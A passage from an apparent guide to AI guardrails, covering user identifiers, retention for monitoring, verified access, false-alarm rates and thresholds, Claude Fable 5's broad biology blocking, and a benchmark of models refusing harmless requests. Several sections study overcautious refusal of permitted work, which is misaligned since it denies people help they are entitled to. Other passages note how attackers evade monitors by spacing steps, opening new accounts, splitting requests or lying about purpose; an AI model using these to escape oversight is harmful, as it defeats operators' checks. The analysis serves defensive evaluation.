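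### Identifying users behind another company's product

The bank's customers have accounts with the bank, not with the company that runs the model. Unless the bank passes on an identifier for each customer, that company can't tell whether 30 suspicious requests came from one customer or from 30.

A safety identifier is a stable code that the bank sends with each request from the same customer. OpenAI recommends making it by hashing the customer's username or email address, which produces a string that doesn't show the original. Someone who knows the method and has a list of addresses can still identify customers by hashing the list and looking for matches. For visitors who haven't logged in, the bank can send a code for the session, but that code won't link the visit to a later one. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes passing such codes to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

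Identifiers also protect the bank's other customers. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, an organisation that exceeds the limits for suspicious cyber activity may temporarily lose access to the affected models. If the organisation sends identifiers, OpenAI can instead restrict the individual user, after human review and warnings. The bank can appeal before the seven-day restriction ends.

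A high-confidence violation has harsher consequences under OpenAI's general safety checks. OpenAI blocks the identifier completely and currently cannot unblock an individual one. The penalty is severe if the classifier is wrong. A determined attacker could still avoid it by opening a new account with the bank, so OpenAI asks developers to prevent blocked users from doing this.

Identifiers are optional and do not carry over between OpenAI's interfaces or sessions, so the bank has to send the same code each time. Some requests can't be linked even within a single task. The system that monitors Astra for unauthorised actions can still raise an alert on stateless requests with no persistent conversation identifier, but it can't connect them into a trajectory or automatically pause the conversation.

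### Storing conversations for safety

Finding patterns across requests requires keeping the requests or a record of them. Many business customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the model's developer does not keep their prompts or replies. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic replaced zero data retention with a requirement to keep all traffic for 30 days.

By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in limited cases, such as after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires otherwise. It does not use this data to train new models.

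These limits were not enough for some customers. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Microsoft restricted internal use of the models and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt them. A bank, for example, may have promised its customers that no outside company would store their messages. Thirty days is also a compromise for safety, because if an attacker waits five weeks between steps, most of the record of one step will be deleted before the next.

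Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a different arrangement, announced in September 2026. A company can keep the data in its own cloud storage under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of the data and send any flags to the company, whose staff can then investigate.

This suits a bank worried about a rogue employee or a stolen password. It offers less protection if the customer is the attacker, because the flags would go to the people under suspicion. It is also unclear how well it would detect an attack spread over several companies that each hold their own data.

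Until the new system is ready, eligible companies can use Fable with zero retention for their internal business applications. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says the real-time classifiers still apply to their traffic. Anthropic had argued that checking each interaction and then discarding it was not enough, so it is accepting a gap in its defences for these customers. It still stores most other users' conversations.

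OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar plan called Private Safety Processing. For zero-retention customers, OpenAI currently checks each interaction in isolation. The new system would look for patterns in data that stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's servers encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI's staff would receive the type and severity of a problem but not the conversation.

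OpenAI was testing the system with early customers when it announced the plan in August, and said it would publish a technical paper in September. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that outsiders could not check whether the system could find patterns without anybody at OpenAI reading the messages until the paper was published. The design also makes it harder for OpenAI to correct mistakes on its own. A customer who wants to appeal may have to choose between revealing the conversation and accepting the restriction.

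### Access for verified users

Verified-access programmes help people such as security researchers, whose work can keep triggering the guard. Users prove who they are and what work they do, and the developer relaxes some restrictions for them. OpenAI and Anthropic both have programmes for cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI still monitors approved users and blocks the most dangerous requests.

The table shows how often Astra completed different kinds of work with and without Daybreak Blue, one level of access in OpenAI's cybersecurity programme. OpenAI published the figures.

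| Task | Standard access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit to prove that a vulnerability is real | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulating attacks to test an organisation's defences | 7.4% | 76.9% |

With Daybreak Blue, Astra also completed all the tasks in finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities. In a separate test with a wider range of cyber requests, it fully completed only 3.5% of them, so the programme does not remove every restriction.

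These results show that verified access is very useful to defenders, but they do not measure how often vetting approves an attacker or rejects an honest applicant.

An approved account is also more useful to a thief than an ordinary one. OpenAI includes compromised trusted accounts in its threat model and requires individual members to turn on extra account security before they can use Daybreak Blue. Each approval covers a particular person or service, a particular model and a particular product, which limits what a thief can do with a stolen login.

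## False alarms and the choice of threshold

Even an accurate guardrail may stop mostly innocent people, because very few people misuse the service. Suppose 100 out of a million conversations are harmful. A guardrail with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.05% flags 90 of them, along with about 500 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about 15% of its flags are correct.

If a share *π* of conversations is harmful, recall is *r* and the false positive rate is *f*, then

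precision = *rπ* / (*rπ* + *f*(1 − *π*))

When misuse is this rare, reducing false positives improves precision much more than increasing recall does. Catching all 100 harmful conversations would raise precision from 15% to 17%, while halving the false positive rate would raise it to 26%. For half of the flags to be correct, the guardrail could wrongly flag only about one harmless conversation in 11,000. To show this accuracy, an operator would need to test it on about 33,000 harmless conversations without a false alarm.

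A false positive rate of 0.05% is already low. Anthropic's production system flagged about 0.05% of live traffic, counting both correct and mistaken flags. The prompted classifier in Sheoran and Hao's study wrongly flagged 45% of a set of harmless but alarming messages.

Whether a precision of 15% is acceptable depends on what the operator does with a flag. At five minutes per flag, a reviewer would need about 49 hours to check all 590, which is manageable for a service with a million conversations. An operator that banned every flagged user would lock out more than five innocent people for each guilty one.

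False alarms also affect some users more than others. If all 500 were in the 2% of conversations that are about biology, the guardrail would wrongly flag one in 40 of those conversations.

### False alarms over many turns

If each harmless turn has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in 50 turns is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

Errors within one conversation usually aren't independent, because the user tends to stay on one subject and a guardrail that re-reads the history receives the same misleading words at every turn. A nurse who asks about overdoses may trigger it repeatedly, while somebody planning a holiday may never trigger it.

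The table compares three invented cases, all with an average false alarm rate of 0.1% per turn over 50 turns.

| How the errors are distributed | Conversations interrupted | Average false alarms in each of those |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 4.9% | 1.0 |
| Only in 2% of conversations, at 5% per turn | 1.8% | 2.7 |
| At every turn of a few conversations | 0.1% | 50 |

The total number of false alarms is the same in each case, but when errors are related, they affect fewer people, who may find the service unusable. A rate per turn doesn't show what share of conversations are interrupted or how often the same users are affected, so an operator should measure both.

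### Weighing one error against another

Choosing a threshold means deciding how many false alarms are worth accepting to prevent one missed violation. If a guardrail's scores are well calibrated, so that a score of 0.02 means a 2% chance of harm, the best threshold is

*τ* = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

Suppose that wrongly stopping the carer does 1 unit of harm and helping the intruder does 49. The bank should then stop any request with more than a 2% chance of coming from an intruder. If it responds to flags more gently, for example by giving a partial answer, and this reduces the harm of a false alarm to 0.2 units, the threshold falls to about 0.4% and the bank is justified in flagging more people.

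For their cyberattack detectors, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave a weight of 50 to the rate of false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 to the rate of missed attacks, and 2 to the rate of false alarms on harmless traffic that resembles an attack. They reason that attacks are very rare and that a detector should almost never flag ordinary users but may occasionally flag a harmless question about cybersecurity.

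These weights apply to error rates rather than to individual errors, so a larger weight on false positives does not necessarily make a false alarm count more than a missed attack. If one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, a one-point rise in the false positive rate affects about 10,000 times as many conversations as a one-point rise in the miss rate. With a weight of 50 on the false positive rate and 5 on the miss rate, each missed attack then counts about 1,000 times as much as each false alarm on ordinary traffic.

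An earlier version of the study gave missed attacks a weight of 1. The table shows how the selected probe performed when the researchers chose its threshold under each weight. They may also have picked a different training run for each weight.

| | Weight of 5 for misses | Weight of 1 for misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Benign multi-turn lookalikes flagged | 11.5% | 1.6% |
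| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 16.7% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 26.3% | 39.4% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 42.5% | 69.6% |

Operators with other priorities would choose differently between these two settings. The next table gives the weighted average error for three of the rates above: ordinary prompts flagged, multi-turn attacks missed and multi-turn lookalikes flagged.

| Weights for ordinary prompts, missed attacks and lookalikes | Stricter setting (first column above) | Looser setting (second column above) |
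|---|---|---|
| 50, 5, 2 | **3.3%** | 3.7% |
| 50, 1, 2 | 1.6% | **1.0%** |
| 50, 20, 2 | **8.1%** | 11.1% |
| 50, 5, 20 | 5.3% | **3.2%** |

The last row might suit a company that teaches computer security, since its ordinary customers resemble the lookalikes. With the other two weights at 50 and 2, the looser setting is better whenever the weight for missed attacks is below about 3.4.

The weights also affect which detector looks best. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest error of 16 detectors when misses had a weight of 5, but ranked eighth of 15 when they had a weight of 1. A plain attention probe ranked third at a weight of 1, even though it missed 92% of long attacks and 60% of multi-turn ones. Kramár and colleagues changed the weight because their first choice led to "extremely high false negative rates". The change was sensible, but it shows that choosing the weights requires a judgement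 about which results are acceptable.

### Trade-offs between guardrails

Switching to a different guardrail can sometimes reduce both kinds of error. Kumar and colleagues showed this when they tested 22 guardrails and prompt variants on five sets of harmless prompts and five sets of attacks. The table gives F1 scores for some of them, and a high score on harmless prompts means few false alarms. The delays are from the attack tests.

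| Guardrail | Harmless but alarming prompts (PHTest) | Harmful requests (SAGE) | Disguised attacks (WildJailbreak) | Seconds per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Content Safety | 100.0 | 1.0 | 16.2 | 0.07 |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 93.8 | 92.2 | 78.5 | 0.20 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 89.6 | 83.5 | 60.8 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, simple prompt | 96.3 | 92.5 | 77.8 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, reasoning first | 82.1 | 98.3 | 89.5 | 1.86 |
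| Enkrypt AI | 92.0 | 90.4 | 84.3 | 0.05 |

The two Gemini rows show the trade-off most clearly, because only the prompt differs between them. When Gemini reasoned before giving its verdict, it caught more attacks, but it also flagged more harmless prompts and took over four times as long.

F1 understates the increase in false alarms. On a set of only harmless prompts, a guardrail that passes a share *a* of them has an F1 of 2*a*/(1 + *a*). If PHTest contains only harmless prompts, as its description implies, Gemini's false positive rate rose from about 7% to about 30%.

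Azure's perfect score on PHTest means little, because it also let through nearly all the harmful requests in SAGE. Bedrock did well on the sets in the table but scored only 11.2 on a public collection of harmless prompts, many of which ask the model to play a role. By the same formula, that score means it blocked about 94% of the prompts in the collection. It may have classified the role-play instructions as attempts to override the model's own instructions.

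Kumar and colleagues conclude that these results confirm their hypothesis, but the figures include exceptions. With the simple prompt, Gemini matched or beat OpenAI's service on all ten sets, although it was slower. Enkrypt's product was faster than the one from Guardrails AI and beat it on all ten sets. Because Enkrypt's own staff ran the tests, that result is weak evidence that its product is better. The tests also presented each prompt separately, so they don't show how often these guardrails would interrupt a long conversation.

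### Claude Fable 5 and biology

Anthropic accepted a very high rate of false alarms when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology requests blocked. Its tests had shown that Fable could give somebody developing a biological weapon capabilities they could not get elsewhere. Harmful and useful work can also look alike in this field. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the pathogen the vaccine protects against.

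Anthropic could instead have delayed releasing the model until the classifier was more precise, which it estimated would have taken weeks or months. Blocking biology requests broadly let everyone else use the model in the meantime. This was reasonable because a weaker model still answered most of the blocked requests, but nearly all of the burden fell on people with questions about biology or health.

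At launch, Anthropic reported an average fallback rate of under 5% of sessions, but the rate differed greatly between subjects. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that harmless requests triggered the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task.

Anthropic changed the classifier in August. It rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Fable could now usually explain lab results, discuss symptoms and help students learn biology, and it could give healthcare professionals more support with clinical tasks.

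If the tests used the same mix of requests before and after, about 85% of the biology requests that triggered a fallback at launch did so only because the boundary was broad or the classifier imprecise. Some of the reduction could also come from harmful requests that the new classifier misses. Anthropic says the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research, which leaves the miss rate unclear.

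With the new classifier, Anthropic keeps a smaller safety margin, blocking fewer requests that are very likely harmless. It still blocks dual-use requests, so a toxicologist may have noticed little improvement.

Flags can fall because the rules changed as well as because detection improved. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that users of Claude Code, its coding tool, can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards than from the previous safeguards on Fable 5. Part of this reduction came from allowing Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities. The new rules permit some requests that the old classifier had correctly blocked, so the 60% doesn't measure how much more accurate the classifier became.

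False alarms can also rise after a launch. When Anthropic made its hidden restrictions on AI research visible, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might "experience more false positives" while the company refined the classifiers to respond to new threats.

### What fallback did to benchmarks

Fallback made it hard for outsiders to measure Fable's ability, because a weaker model answered some of the test questions. The figures below come from *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article.

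| Tasks | Share that Fable 5 refused or passed to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis's index of ten tests | About 8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic questions | 9% |
| Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for agents | About 35% |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

All of these rates are higher than the rate for ordinary sessions at launch. An operator therefore can't use the average for another operator's users to predict how often a guardrail will interrupt its own.

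Testers also had to decide whether to count the fallback answers as Fable's. Artificial Analysis did, while the testing company Vals AI published results both with and without them. The difference was small on Vals AI's overall index (75.1% against 74.9%). But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, counting refusals as failures lowered Fable's score from 93.2% to 55.6% and its rank from second to 94th.

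The GPQA gap of almost 38 points consists of questions that Fable's safeguards blocked and Opus answered correctly. The safeguards therefore blocked at least that share of the exam questions. The score without fallback shows how much of Fable's ability users could access, but it is a poor measure of the model's scientific knowledge.

Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had answered. On Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks that Fable completed alone and 17.6% for tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus. The two groups contained different tasks, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the switch alone.

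### When the user explains

After a false alarm, users often explain what they meant. *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) introduces CarryOnBench, which tests whether a model becomes useful after such an explanation. It tests the models themselves, but a guardrail that checks the whole conversation also has to decide whether the explanation should change its initial judgement.

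The test starts with 398 requests that look harmful but have an innocent purpose. In one, a user asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media and later explains that they are taking a marketing course. A language model wrote the user's later messages, following a planned sequence of moves such as explaining the purpose, rewording the request or objecting to the refusal. This produced 5,970 conversations averaging four replies each.

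For each request, Zheng and colleagues listed about 18 harmless pieces of information that the user needed. They measured usefulness as the share of this list that the model's replies covered. Another model rated each reply for harm from 1 to 5, and a conversation counted as harmful if any reply scored at least 4.

The table shows results for five of the 14 models. The first three columns of figures give usefulness, and the last gives the share of harmful conversations.

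| Model | First reply | Later replies included, no explanation | Later replies included, with explanation | Harmful: first reply, then with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2% | 28.5% | 49.9% | 7.9%, 12.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.4% | 42.8% | 65.4% | 4.3%, 22.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.5% | 15.3% | 52.5% | 5.6%, 28.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 31.4% | 57.4% | 18.1%, 51.6% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 30.6% | 49.6% | 75.2% | 9.4%, 65.0% |

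All five models became much more useful after an explanation, but the increase in harmful replies varied widely. Claude Haiku 4.5's usefulness rose by almost 30 points and its share of harmful conversations by about four points. Qwen3-Next-80B's usefulness rose by 45 points and its share of harmful conversations by 56.

Longer conversations give a model more chances to cover the checklist and to write something harmful. The column without an explanation accounts for this in the usefulness comparison. For harm, Zheng and colleagues also report the average score of each conversation's worst reply. With Qwen3-Next-80B, that average was 3.9 with an explanation and 3.3 without, so conversation length explains only part of the increase.

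Zheng and colleagues also found that 13 of the 14 models covered more of the checklist when the user explained the purpose over several turns than when the user stated it at the start. The models gave several replies in the first case and only one in the second, so this doesn't show that explaining late works better.

Explaining the purpose raised the usefulness of the next reply by 16.4 points relative to the model's average. Asking again with the purpose included raised it by 14.9 points but increased harm more than twice as much. Objecting or rewording without new information lowered usefulness by 7.1 points. Brief remarks such as "I see, okay" lowered it even more, which Zheng and colleagues suggest happened because the models became more cautious. A simpler explanation is that such remarks contain no request, so the reply has little to add.

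Conversations that began with a complete refusal ended with about the same average harm score as those that began with a helpful answer, between 3.0 and 3.3 after the user's explanation. An operator that counts only first refusals could therefore overestimate both how safe a model is and how unhelpful it is.

### Users who lie

An attacker can give the same explanation as an honest user. Zheng and colleagues took their simulated users' purposes from descriptions that people had checked, so every user was honest. The test is therefore a fair measure of false alarms, but it doesn't show whether a model can detect a lie.

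An explanation is evidence only to the extent that honest users are more likely to give it:

odds of harm afterwards = odds before × P(explanation | harmful) / P(explanation | harmless)

If nine in ten attackers and nine in ten honest users would claim to be taking a marketing course, the claim doesn't help tell them apart. Some explanations still help by narrowing the request. A user who asks what makes a celebrity's writing style distinctive, instead of how to impersonate that person, can get a safe answer whether or not they are honest.

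Answering can be right even when the user's explanation is worthless as evidence. In the example of a million conversations, 85% of the flagged ones were harmless before users gave any explanation. At those odds, answering does more good than harm on average if the harm from helping one attacker is less than about 5.6 times the benefit to one honest user. That is probably true of advice on parody accounts, but help with growing a dangerous pathogen would do more harm than good even if nearly every user were honest.

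The operator can therefore make its checks stricter for more severe harms. For minor harm, it can take the user's word. For access to a bank account, it can require verifiable evidence, such as a registered power of attorney. For work that could contribute to a biological weapon, it can disregard explanations in the chat and ask professionals to apply for verified access. Anthropic's rules for biology now work roughly this way.

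This approach depends on judging severity correctly, which is harder when an attacker splits a dangerous request into parts and gives a plausible reason for each. The guardrail has to base the level of proof on how dangerous the answers would be together, including those the user already has.
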